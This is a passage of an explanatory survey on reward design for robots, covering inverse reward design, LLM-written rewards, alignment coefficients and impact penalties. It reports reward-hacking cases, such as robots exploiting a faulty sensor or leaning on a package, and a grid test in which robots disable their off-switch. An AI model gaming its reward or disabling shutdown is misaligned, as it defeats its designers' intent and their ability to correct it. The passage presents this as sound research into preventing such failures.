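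P(written reward | true reward, environment) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the resulting trajectory)

For each candidate true reward, the method multiplies these probabilities across the environments and then applies Bayesian updating.

Two candidates are a = 3, b = 2 and the average, a = 1.33, b = 1. If β is 1 and the designer could have written equally many rewards leading to either path in each kitchen, the probabilities that she would write a reward leading to the path she chose are over 99.9, 73 and 98 percent in the three kitchens under the first candidate. Under the average, they are 91, 12 and 79 percent. The products are about 0.72 and 0.086, so the evidence favours the first candidate by roughly 8 to 1. Most of the difference comes from kitchen 2, where the designer's choice would have been a mistake under the average reward.

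In practice there are infinitely many candidates, and the method has to plan a trajectory for each one it compares, so it estimates the posterior from random samples. The robot then maximises its expected reward under that posterior. This is simple, but it ignores how uncertain the robot still is.

Ratner and colleagues compared this with ordinary design in two studies. In one, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set rewards for crossing coloured terrain on a grid. In the other, 60 people set four weights for a simulated arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Everyone tried both methods. Writing the rewards separately took 51.4 percent less time on average. It also reduced regret, the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour, by 69.8 percent in new environments. The inference alone does not explain the improvement, because applying it to rewards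 that people had written for all environments at once still left more regret than writing them separately.

In further grid studies, the method's advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. With all five present, people had to balance everything at once anyway, and with only two, the trade-offs were easy under either method. The time saving was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. People also took longer over environments in which few rewards produced the right path, but those rewards led to less regret later, since a reward that passes a harder test is more likely to resemble the true one.

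The participants had an easier job than a real designer, because the researchers showed them the trajectory to produce and gave them all the features they needed. The studies are good evidence that people set weights faster and better when they work on one environment at a time, but they don't show that people would notice a missing feature.

### Letting the robot choose the next test

Divide-and-conquer design leaves the designer to choose which environments to look at. In He and Dragan's method, the robot proposes them. It keeps a posterior over possible true rewards and proposes the environment where it expects the designer's response to reduce its uncertainty the most.

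Suppose the robot considers four laptop penalties equally likely: 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 points per square. Its uncertainty is then 2 bits, equivalent to the answers to two yes-or-no questions. The straight path is 10 squares long, and any laptop covers 4 of them.

| Table the robot could propose | Penalties that favour the detour | Expected information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No laptop | None | 0 bits |
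| Laptop, detour 3 squares longer | 1 and 2 | 1 bit |
| Laptop, detour 6 squares longer | 2 only | 0.81 bits |

These figures assume that the designer always writes a reward that produces the right path. The robot proposes the table with the 3-square detour because that table splits the candidate rewards evenly. Where plausible rewards disagree about the best path, the current reward has a good chance of being wrong, so the calculation can find failures without searching for them directly.

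The exact calculation would take too long, so He and Dragan use 500 sampled rewards and 64 sampled environments, and look only one proposal ahead. Each proposal takes about four minutes to compute.

They tested the method on a simulated three-lane road, where a car had to merge into the left lane among two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six features, including speed and closeness to other cars. They moved the cars and cones around to generate about 274,000 environments for development and 91,000 for deployment. With simulated designers, the environments the robot proposed reduced regret more than random ones or those where the cars and cones stood closest. Some useful proposals looked easy, such as a fairly empty road with two other cars where the current reward made the car crash.

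Fourteen robotics experts from He and Dragan's own institution then designed rewards over four rounds. Nobody knew the true reward this time, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules, such as not colliding and not leaving the road. Rewards designed with the robot's proposals produced the fewest violations. The proposals also exposed near misses that a search for rule violations would have overlooked.

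If a proposed environment reveals a missing feature, the designer can add it, and the robot recalculates its posterior from all her earlier rewards. The method can therefore help with omissions as well as badly chosen weights, provided the robot can propose an environment that reveals the omission.

### Language models that write rewards

Language models can do much of the trial and error. An early paper, *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-3 as the reward function. A user described the behaviour they wanted or gave a few examples, the model labelled each attempt as matching or not, and that label became the reward.

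Later the same year, Ma and colleagues introduced Eureka, in which the language model writes a reward as computer code. It works in rounds:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code without any reward function. It writes 16 reward programs.
2. A simulated robot trains under each program that runs.
3. A fitness function supplied with the task scores the trained policies, for example by how often they succeed.
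4. GPT-4 receives the best program, along with a record of how each term in it changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

The researchers made five runs of five rounds for each task, producing up to 400 programs. The record of individual terms matters because a single score isn't enough to identify why a reward failed. Without that record, average scores on one set of tasks fell by 28.6 percent.

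Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83 percent of 29 simulated tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 percent. Eureka also improved on rewards that people had written, even poor ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that designers generally know which variables matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward. If so, designers can leave that step to Eureka. But Eureka builds its rewards from variables in the simulator's code, so they can't account for a laptop that the code leaves out.

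Eureka also takes the fitness function as given, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it may not match what people want. In one experiment, a person's written feedback on how a simulated humanoid ran replaced the automatic record. The resulting humanoid was a bit slower, but a large majority of 20 users preferred it to the one trained on Eureka's original best reward.

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) automates that kind of feedback with a vision-language model, which can interpret video as well as text. The model divides the instruction into steps, scores each step from videos of the robot, describes what went wrong and revises the reward. In one task, a humanoid had to walk up to a package, maintain contact with it and push it to a target. The robot soon succeeded every time, but it did so by leaning on the package with its torso.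 The model identified the weak hand contact and changed the reward so that moving the package counted only while both hands touched it. Ratings of how closely the robot followed the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. A robot trained with Eureka's reward threw the package and scored 0.28.

Across four humanoid tasks, the new method averaged 0.70 on this scale, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for human-written rewards, although Eureka completed slightly more tasks. The ratings came from another vision-language model, which may have missed the same things as the model that revised the rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared several automated methods and found that high scores can also hide unnatural or even harmful behaviour. In the package task, the instruction specified contact, whereas an instruction to bring the coffee would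 not mention a laptop.

### Checking a reward against a person's rankings

A designer can also check a reward before training anything with it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how far a reward ranks behaviour as a person does. The person compares pairs of trajectories, and the coefficient is

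(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

where P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order and Q the number they rank in opposite orders. X counts pairs tied only under the reward, and Y counts pairs tied only for the person. The result runs from −1, for opposite rankings, to 1, for identical ones.

Suppose a driving reward gives 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that drives safely 90 percent of the time and crashes otherwise averages 4 points, so the reward ranks it above a parked car. Most people would rather stay parked. The safe trip, the risky car, the parked car and the crash form six pairs. The reward orders five of them as most people would and reverses one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

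The coefficient depends heavily on which trajectories the person ranks. If they all come from tables without laptops, the coffee robot's flawed reward could get a perfect score of 1. Muslimani and colleagues warn that a narrow sample can hide misalignment elsewhere, and recommend ranking trajectories that show clearly different behaviour.

A test of the coefficient with 11 practitioners used a small grid version of Singh and colleagues' task about a hungry and thirsty creature. Participants saw an "expert" ranking of 12 trajectories and chose the better of two reward functions. They picked the one that trained the better policy 65 percent of the time without the coefficient and 93 percent of the time with it. The ranking came from the task's own score, so it was more consistent than a real person's might be.

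Writing a reward is harder than choosing between two. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. All could see how much reward their weights gave to sample landings, and six also saw the coefficient. Spacecraft trained on those six people's rewards reached the landing pad in 63 percent of attempts, compared with 20 percent for the other five. The groups were small and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Participants with the coefficient also reported a 30 percent lower workload, but the work was still slow. They adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for participants without it.

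The same researchers therefore developed Soft-TAC, which finds the weights automatically. It replaces the count of matching pairs with a smooth function of the difference in reward, so an algorithm can improve the weights in small steps. The function levels off for large differences, which limits the influence of pairs that a person labelled wrongly. In Lunar Lander, Soft-TAC's rewards gave a 70 percent success rate and the standard way of learning from preferences gave 50 percent, though the difference could be due to chance. The game's own reward gave 100 percent. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, Soft-TAC reduced the average lap time from 276.0 seconds with the default reward to 270.7 seconds.

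With Soft-TAC, the designer compares behaviour instead of choosing numbers, but in both tasks she still has to supply the features. In their Lunar Lander study, Muslimani and colleagues assumed that the eight features were sufficient.

### What the designer has to be able to generate

These methods can prevent a failure only if the designer can generate the situation that would cause it before deployment. He and Dragan say in a footnote that their method works best when the development environments include every scenario the robot could meet later, and that otherwise the robot may fail in ways nobody anticipated. Their driving experiment came close to meeting this condition, because the deployment roads had the same kinds of cars and cones as the development roads, and the cars' positions varied less on the deployment roads.

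A kitchen simulator that varies the cups, plates and chairs but contains no laptops does not meet the condition. The designer can't write a separate reward for a table with a laptop, and the robot can't propose one. A language model can train policies and revise the reward for hundreds of rounds without any policy damaging a laptop, and a person who ranks the resulting trajectories won't see any such damage to mark down.

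The UN vehicle rules don't depend entirely on testing before release. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of one of the proposals, describes a system for monitoring and reporting problems after deployment. The drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and this monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a meeting report published by GlobalAutoRegs. A robot manufacturer could likewise keep control of the reward and revise it as reports come in. It would no longer need to foresee every situation, but it would have to learn of each omission before many users suffered from it.

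## Second position: the robot should treat the written reward as evidence

Supporters of the second position want the robot to be careful before anyone reports a problem, because a manufacturer that waits for reports will revise the reward only after a robot has ruined someone's laptop. The robot keeps the written reward but treats it as evidence of what the designer wanted, interpreted in light of the situations she had in mind when she wrote it. The coffee robot's reward has no penalty for damaging laptops, but the test tables had no laptops on them, so the omission isn't evidence that the designer doesn't care about such damage.

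Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named this approach inverse reward design in 2017 and compared it to how people interpret speech. If someone says that some of the apples are red, a listener usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Just as the meaning of a statement depends on what else the speaker could have said, the meaning of a written reward depends on which other rewards would have served the designer equally well.

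### From the written reward back to the true one

In the paper's running example, a designer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping to dirt paths and off the grass. She never considers lava, and the robot encounters it after deployment.

The method rests on the assumption that Ratner and colleagues later borrowed: designers tend to write rewards that work well in the training environment. In full, the probability that the designer writes a particular proxy is

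P(proxy | w) = exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

Here w is a candidate set of true weights, and φ lists the features of the trajectory that the proxy produces in the training environment. The product w·φ is that trajectory's reward under the candidate weights, and β is the designer's reliability. The normalising constant Z(w) sums exp(β × w·φ) over every proxy she could have written, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Bayesian updating turns the robot's prior, its probabilities before it received the proxy, into the posterior.

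Suppose the training map offers two paths, one with 8 squares of dirt and the other with 6 squares, 4 of them grass. The robot loses 1 point for every square it crosses. Alice could write a proxy that leads to either path, and she writes one that leads to the dirt path. The robot considers grass weights of 0 and −1 and lava weights of −10, 0 and +10, and starts by treating all six combinations as equally likely. With β = 1, the results are as follows.

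| Grass weight | Chance that Alice writes this proxy | Posterior with lava at −10 | Posterior with lava at 0 | Posterior with lava at +10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| −1 | 88% | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| Either | | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The robot becomes fairly sure that Alice dislikes grass but learns nothing about lava. No training path crosses lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z(w). The posterior on lava therefore equals the prior, whatever lava weight Alice wrote, as long as the prior treats the two weights as independent. If the robot started out believing that people who dislike grass tend to dislike lava too, the evidence about grass would shift its view of lava.

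### The normalising constant

Dividing by Z(w) stops the robot from favouring weights just because they raise the score of every path. If all the training paths crossed the same three squares of gravel, a large positive weight on gravel would raise w·φ equally for the path Alice chose and for every alternative, so the division would cancel the increase.

Z(w) is very hard to compute because Alice could have written infinitely many proxies, and the robot has to solve a planning problem to find φ for each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One is to add up the terms for only a random sample of proxies. They found that it helped to include the candidate w itself in the sum.

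The other shortcut sums over trajectories instead of proxies. This turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot infers a reward from demonstrations. The robot works out what it would have done in the training environment under the written reward, then learns as if Alice had demonstrated that behaviour β times. The more it trusts her as a designer, the larger β is. The shortcut works because, under the method's central assumption, a written reward conveys only which behaviour is good in the training environment.

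### Planning for the worst

A robot that is uncertain about lava still has to choose a path. Suppose the straight path to the target is 8 squares long, including 2 of lava, and a detour over dirt is 12 squares long.

| Lava weight | Straight path | Detour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | −28 | −12 |
| 0 | −8 | −12 |
| +10 | +12 | −12 |
| Average | −8 | −12 |
| Worst case | −28 | −12 |

A robot that maximises its average reward over the posterior crosses the lava, just as it would if it treated the proxy as the true reward. Averaging always gives the same plan as using the average weights, so the uncertainty around that average has no effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot compare plans by their worst case over a sample of weights from the posterior, which leads it to go round the lava.

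Since the training map contains no information about lava, the robot's caution comes entirely from its prior. If the prior had ranged only from −1 to +1, the worst case on the straight path would have been −10, and even the cautious robot would have crossed the lava. If the average lava weight under the prior were below −2, a robot would avoid the lava even without worst-case planning. So someone still has to decide in advance how bad an unknown thing could be, though this is much easier than listing the unknown things.

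The robot can take the worst case once for the whole trajectory or separately at every step. Suppose it meets lava and ice, and has drawn two reward functions from its posterior. In one, lava is worth −10 and ice +10, and in the other the values are reversed. A path that crosses one square of each scores 0 under both, so a worst case for the whole trajectory makes the path look harmless. If the robot takes the worst case at each step, it assumes −10 for both squares. This is more pessimistic than any single sampled reward function, but it was substantially more robust in a preliminary comparison, since the robot can avoid a path even when no single sample scores all of its terrain badly.

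#### Why the worst case needs a reference point

Under worst-case planning, but not average-case planning, the robot's choice can depend on an arbitrary decision about where to measure from. Suppose the robot can carry a cup 10 or 20 centimetres above the table, and doesn't know whether the designer wants cups high or low. The weight on height could be −1 or +1 per centimetre. If the robot measures height from the table, the worst possible scores for the low and high positions are −10 and −20, so it carries the cup low. If it measures from a shelf 30 centimetres above the table, the same positions have heights of −20 and −10. Their worst possible scores are also −20 and −10, so it carries the cup high.

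Rewards only mean something in comparison with other rewards. Before the robot takes a worst case, it has to fix something that every candidate reward scores the same, and measure from there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

- The starting state. A robot that is very unsure about everything else then stays where it is.
- The average features of its behaviour in training. An unsure robot then tries to behave as it did there.
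- The range of other trajectories available on the current map, so that a path scores well only if it compares well with the alternatives under every candidate.

The training average worked best. The paper attributes this to the similarity between its training and test maps, which usually let the robot find a path much like the ones it had taken before. It says the right choice is likely to vary with the situation.

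### Lavaland

Tests of the method used small grid maps called Lavaland. Training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. Test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. The measure was the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

In the side-effect condition, the robot had an indicator for each type of terrain, including lava, but lava never appeared in training. A robot that took the proxy reward literally often drove through lava. With inverse reward design, the robot treated the reward weight for lava as unknown and went around it.

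Another condition modelled reward hacking. The robot had two sensors, each with its own indicators for grass, dirt and target, and in training they always agreed. On the test map, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. A literal robot would head for the lava if its proxy reward relied on the sensor that read lava as the target. With inverse reward design, the robot also considered proxies based on the other sensor, which would have worked just as well in training, so it went to a target that both sensors identified. The same calculation handled both kinds of failure without the robot being told which to expect.

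These two conditions make the problem easier, because a designer who forgot about lava would be unlikely to build a lava indicator. In a harder version, the robot received no labels, only 50 raw measurements per square, whose typical values depended on the terrain. The intended proxy gave +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The designer could turn this into a usable reward by fitting a linear formula to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. Lava produced unfamiliar measurements, and many formulas that fitted the examples equally well would have assigned different rewards to it. The robot therefore avoided lava, with results close to those in the easier conditions.

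Results were much weaker when the designer instead trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target and based the reward on those labels. The classifier had no label for lava, so it had to give lava squares one of the familiar labels. On a map with several lava squares, there was a fair chance that it would label at least one as a target. Literal robots did worse as a result. Inverse reward design also did worse, partly because the labels left out much of the information that made lava look unusual. This matters for real robots, whose rewards often depend on object detectors.

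The measure also favours cautious robots because it counts only contact with lava. A robot that never left its starting square would score perfectly. The researchers drew the proxy rewards at random in the easier conditions and fixed one themselves in the harder ones, so the experiment did not test rewards written by human designers. Lavaland shows only that the inference works when its assumptions hold.

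### The price of caution

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids unfamiliar good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. In the table above, if the strange squares turn out to be worth +10 each, the cautious robot ends with −12 when it could have had +12. In a kitchen this would happen daily. The coffee robot would go round a laptop, but also round a napkin, a newspaper or a patch of sunlight that looked odd to its camera. If the user bought a new tablecloth, every path would be unfamiliar, and a robot that used its starting state as the reference point might not move at all. The suggested remedy is for the robot to ask the designer about whatever it is unsure of.

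Other weaknesses are more technical. The robot must solve planning problems repeatedly during inference, which is slow in anything larger than a grid. The rewards are linear, so the posterior can't come close to the true reward unless some weighting of the available features does. The model of the designer assumes simple random errors, but real designers probably repeat the same mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge all three weaknesses and propose approximate planners, richer error models and experiments with people.

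#### A narrower worst case

One way to make a robot less cautious is to have it plan for a smaller set of possible rewards. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) start from Laidlaw and colleagues' idea that a reasonable proxy correlates with the true reward under ordinary behaviour. They take all the rewards that have a given correlation r with the proxy under a reference policy, and look for the policy with the best worst-case performance across that set. Every reward in the set has the same average under the reference policy, which provides the reference point needed for worst-case planning.

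After some algebra, the guaranteed improvement over the reference policy comes to

r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²)

where G is the gain in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations, and D says how far the new policy's visits to states and actions depart from the reference policy's. Suppose r is 0.6. An ambitious policy with G = 1 and D = 2 has a guarantee of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so it might make things worse. A modest policy with G = 0.5 and D = 0.3 has a guarantee of 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12. The robot prefers the modest one. If a policy visits states that the reference policy never visits, D becomes infinite, because the true reward there could be anything. This is the lava argument again, with human habits in place of the training map.

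Liu and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, including traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing. It had better worst-case results than the earlier method of Laidlaw and colleagues and roughly matched it on the true reward. To make the robot less pessimistic, they also tried a version that considers only weighted sums of known features. That version did best when the worst case came from the proxy's own features, but it did worse when the researchers added features of the true reward that the proxy lacked, while the general version's results barely changed. Restricting the robot to known features therefore makes it less pessimistic but weakens its protection against the kind of omission that ruins the laptop. There is also no principled way to choose r, which nobody can measure without knowing the true reward.

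#### Discounting instead of refusing

A softer option is to count uncertain rewards for less. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gives each action the score

average value / [1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)]

where σₘ measures how much several learned estimates of the action's value disagree, σₕ measures how much human raters disagree about its reward, and the other letters are settings (β here has nothing to do with a person's reliability). With λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, an action worth 8 with both disagreements at 3 scores 8/7, or about 1.1. An action worth 5 with both at 0.2 scores 5/1.4, or about 3.6, so the robot takes the safer one.

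In the main result, on a 10 × 10 grid with three traps that offered tempting but false rewards, the method cut visits to the traps by 93.6 percent compared with a standard learner, from about 4,290 to 274 over the last 100 attempts. There are good reasons not to rely heavily on this. The three raters were simulated, and Singha programmed one of them to give erratic rewards at the traps, so their disagreement was bound to point to the traps. Real people who have all forgotten about laptops would agree perfectly, so the robot would have no disagreement to learn from. On the smallest grid, the robot's true return was −4.0, which is better than the standard learner's −19.8 but the same as a robot would get by wandering for all 40 steps, at −0.1 each, without reaching the goal.

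The formula has a flaw too, which is another form of the missing reference point problem. When an action's average value is negative, dividing by a larger number brings the score closer to zero. An action worth −8 with high disagreement scores −1.1 and beats an action worth −5 with low disagreement, which scores −3.6. Singha proves that the discount penalises uncertainty only for positive values. If all of a robot's options have negative values, like the paths in the lava table, it could end up preferring the most uncertain one.

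### Asking the designer

Caution has fewer drawbacks if the robot can resolve its doubts by asking. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turns reward design into a series of questions. In each one, the robot proposes a few reward functions and the designer picks the best.

Their example is a program that books flights. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She first writes a reward that counts only the price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a layover. After she adds a penalty for layovers, it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, so she stops there. She has forgotten overnight flights because the program never wrongly chose one, and it books one the next time. Ordinary inverse reward design can't help much, because Alice's final reward shows only that the $7 flight was the best on the list, which is compatible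 with any view of overnight flights.

In the active version, the program asks Alice about flights that aren't the best. It offers her two rewards that don't penalise layovers, so neither leads to the $7 flight. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, so the program can infer that she would pay to avoid flying overnight. With five candidate rewards, a single open choice has 5 possible answers, but a series of pairwise comparisons can reveal which of 120 possible rankings is hers.

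The robot picks the question it expects to be most informative, using the same kind of calculation that He and Dragan later used to propose test environments. A question can be a short list of rewards or a few sliders. With sliders, Alice sets the weights of one to three features while the robot holds the others at values it chose to make her answer informative. She can judge each setting by watching the behaviour it produces, without having to think about weights in the abstract.

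Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on a flight-booking task with 20 features and a navigation task with 20 objects. After as few as five answers, even randomly chosen small questions led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, and well-chosen questions did better still. The simulated designers made errors at exactly the rate the robot assumed, but real people won't.

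Like ordinary inverse reward design, the method can't reveal the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment. Mindermann and colleagues suggest actively choosing the environments as well, which He and Dragan later did.

Even a badly wrong reward can reduce the amount of feedback people have to give. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from the written reward and corrects it with feedback. In a simulated pandemic, the method started with a reward whose penalty for critical cases was 20 times too small, but it still needed less data than a method that learned the whole reward from scratch.

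### What the person expected the robot to do

Inverse reward design assumes that a single true reward applies both in the environment the designer had in mind and in the one the robot encounters. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) reject this assumption in *Expectation Alignment*. They argue that people write rewards to produce a behaviour they have in mind, and rely on their own beliefs about the robot and its surroundings to predict what the robot will do. If those beliefs are wrong, a reward that would work perfectly in the environment the person imagines can fail in the real one.

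Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that sometimes no single reward satisfies a person's expectations both in the person's model of the task and in reality. Their proof uses a robot that can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The robot's supervisor has mixed up the switches, so any reward the supervisor would approve makes the robot press the wrong one.

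The example depends on attaching the reward to the switches. If the supervisor could reward the safe state itself, one reward would work however the switches were wired, since a robot that knew the wiring would press the correct one. The argument therefore applies when people reward means instead of ends, which they often do. Mechergui and Sreedharan cite evidence that people write both the goal and their preferred solution into a reward.

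Their alternative is to infer the designer's expectations. Suppose the coffee robot's designer believes that the arm can't lift a cup high enough to clear a laptop, so she sees no need to penalise moving a cup over one. The robot has a description of her beliefs and works out every plan that would be optimal if they were true. None of these plans passes above the laptop, so the robot lists that space as somewhere she may want it to avoid. It lists the places that all these plans visit as possible goals. The robot then looks for a plan it can actually carry out that reaches all the possible goals and avoids all the possibly forbidden places. If there is one, it can act without asking. If there isn't, it asks whether it needs to avoid the places that get in the way.

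The lists are conservative, containing everything the person really cares about and many places that no plan happened to need. In tests on five kinds of grid with 9 to 144 squares, the method needed an average of 1.4 to 14 questions per problem and always took less than five minutes. By design, it never violated an expectation.

A version of inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average, but the comparison was uneven. This version could not ask questions, and to save time the researchers had replaced its posterior with fixed rewards for everything on the two lists. The result is better evidence about the value of asking questions than about inverse reward design. The largest assumption is that the robot already has an accurate description of what the person believes. If a coffee robot knew that its designer had pictured an empty table, it could easily guess why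 she left out the laptop.

### Limiting the damage a wrong reward can do

Every method so far tries to work out what the designer meant, or at least which rewards she might have meant. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) skip that step. They assume the designer will notice a mistake and correct the reward, and they want the robot to leave the world in a state where the correction still helps. The robot should therefore be more careful to avoid damage that can't be undone, such as breaking a machine, than mistakes that are easily put right, such as going to the wrong place.

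Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the robot some auxiliary rewards that have nothing to do with its task. Before each action, the robot estimates how well it could do on each of them if it took the action, and how well if it did nothing. It then subtracts a penalty from its ordinary reward:

penalty = λ × (sum of the changes, ignoring sign) / (sum of the values after doing nothing)

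Suppose a robot can either go round a crate or push it into a corner, where nobody can retrieve it. If the robot does nothing, the best it could achieve on three auxiliary rewards is 10, 8 and 6. If it pushes the crate, the best it could achieve is 10, 2 and 3. The penalty for pushing is the total change, 9, divided by the total after doing nothing, 24, and multiplied by λ. With λ = 0.67, the penalty is about 0.25. If reaching the goal earns 1 point, that is enough to make the robot take a few extra steps to go round the crate.

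The auxiliary rewards can be random. Turner and colleagues made each one by assigning a random number to every state of the grid, and five were enough in the crate task. They argue that this works because an irreversible act interferes with many goals. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, and probably with the designer's real goal.

The robot is penalised for gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise it would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because a robot that stays on can achieve more on every auxiliary reward. The robot also compares each action with doing nothing now, not with never having acted. In one test, a robot earns its reward by saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. If it compared the world with one in which it had never acted, the intact vase would count as a lasting change, so the robot would collect its reward and then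 put the vase back on the belt to break.

Turner and colleagues ran five small grid tests:

| Test | Ordinary robot | Attainable utility preservation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't push the crate into a corner | Fails | Passes |
| Don't bump into a person | Fails | Passes |
| Don't disable the off-switch | Fails | Passes |
| Don't undo the rescue of the vase | Passes | Passes |
| Don't stop a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes |

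The successful version had a perfect model of its surroundings and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned by trial and error, without a model, passed every test except the off-switch test. It compared disabling the switch with waiting one step, after which it could still disable the switch, so it found very little difference between the two. With the settings used, the penalty before scaling was 1 when it should have been about 250.

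The size of λ also matters. Finishing the task ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero and made the penalty exactly λ. The goal was worth 1 point, so a robot with λ above 1 never finished. Turner and colleagues recommend starting with a high λ and lowering it until the robot does something useful, so that any error leaves the robot doing too little rather than too much.

This approach deals with one weakness of inverse reward design. The robot need not avoid a napkin or a new tablecloth, because neither reduces what it could achieve later. But the coffee robot will protect the laptop only if its description of the world distinguishes a working laptop from a ruined one and its planner predicts that a spill would ruin it. The approach also gives no special weight to what people value. A scratch on an heirloom may barely change what the robot can do, while clearing away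 a week's rubbish may change it a great deal, even though the user would welcome it.

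## Third position: the user should determine what the robot optimises

Supporters of the third position want the robot's objective to come from the person it works for. If the robot scratched an heirloom, the owner would object at once, even if the scratch hardly limited what the robot could do later. The designer still writes a starting reward, but the user changes it by pushing the robot's arm, choosing between paths or saying what they want.

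### The three premises

The argument for this position rests on three premises:

1. Any reward fixed before deployment will omit something that matters later.
2. The user is present when the omission shows.
3. Users want different things, and what each of them wants changes.

The first premise, like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, supports updating the reward but doesn't establish who should update it. Only the other two premises support giving that role to the user.

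The second premise is about timing. The coffee robot crosses the table in a few seconds. A user standing beside it can see the cup heading for the laptop and grab the arm, while the manufacturer will hear about the laptop afterwards, if at all. The user's task is also easier than the designer's was, because she only has to recognise that the laptop is in danger, not imagine every object that might lie on a table.

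The third premise would matter even if the manufacturer learned of every problem instantly. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that people's objectives differ, and can change between tasks or even from day to day. Suppose one user would deduct 2 points for every metre the cup travels above her laptop. Another has an old laptop with a waterproof cover and would deduct only 0.5. With the paths from the first section, the detour is better only if the penalty exceeds 1 point per metre, so the first user wants the detour and the second wants the straight path. No single weight gives both users the path they want. The manufacturer could add a setting for laptops, but it can't add settings for disagreements it hasn't thought of.

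The third premise also causes trouble when several people share a robot, because they may want different things, and one of them may want something that defeats the robot's purpose. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) studies a robot that learns from several simulated users as it works. In one task, it carries an object past a wall with two gaps. One user wants it to take the low gap, two want the high gap, and one of those two also wants it to move slowly. A fourth user wants the object put down just outside the goal area, so the robot would fail the task if it did what this user wants.

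Jeon and colleagues favour robots that stay uncertain about their reward and keep learning from people, whether designers or users. They think taking control away from designers might be desirable for home robots, but not for driverless cars, where designers may need to fix some constraints in advance.

### Reading an act as a choice

Few users will want to write down weights, so the robot has to infer them from what users do. Jeon and colleagues propose a general method called reward-rational choice. The robot treats whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options and assumes people tend to choose options that lead to higher reward.

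To use the method, the robot needs to know which options the person had. It also needs a grounding, a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour. A robot can calculate the reward of a path across the table, but not the reward of a push or a sentence, so it has to work out which path the push or sentence stands for. The probability of an act is then

P(act) = exp(β × reward of the path it stands for) / sum of the same expression over all the options

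This is the formula for noisily rational choice from the first section, extended to any number of options and any kind of act.

The coffee robot starts with the two candidate rewards from the first section, a 10 percent probability that the laptop matters, and β = 5. The user could give it evidence in three ways.

The choice in the first section, where the user sees both paths and picks the detour, is a **comparison**. The options are the two paths themselves.

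The user pushes the moving arm to the left, which sends it round the laptop on the 1.4-metre detour. She wasn't shown a list of options, so the robot has to assume what else she could have done. She could have pushed in any direction with any force, but to keep the calculation short, suppose her only alternatives were to leave the arm alone or to push it right, onto a 1.6-metre path that also avoids the laptop.

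The user switches the arm off after 0.3 metres, just before it reaches the laptop, instead of doing nothing. Switching off counts as choosing a path that ends there, and doing nothing counts as choosing the rest of the straight path. Here the robot also needs a value for delivering the coffee, since otherwise standing still would always score best. Suppose delivery earns 1 point. Stopping then scores −0.3 for length and −0.2 for tilt, or −0.5 in total. Carrying on scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 if the laptop doesn't matter and 1 − 2.0 = −1.0 if it does.

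| Act | Chance of the act if the laptop matters | Chance if it does not | Posterior that the laptop matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picks the detour | 88.1% | 11.9% | 45% |
| Pushes the arm left | 66.5% | 11.4% | 39% |
| Switches the arm off | 92.4% | 18.2% | 36% |

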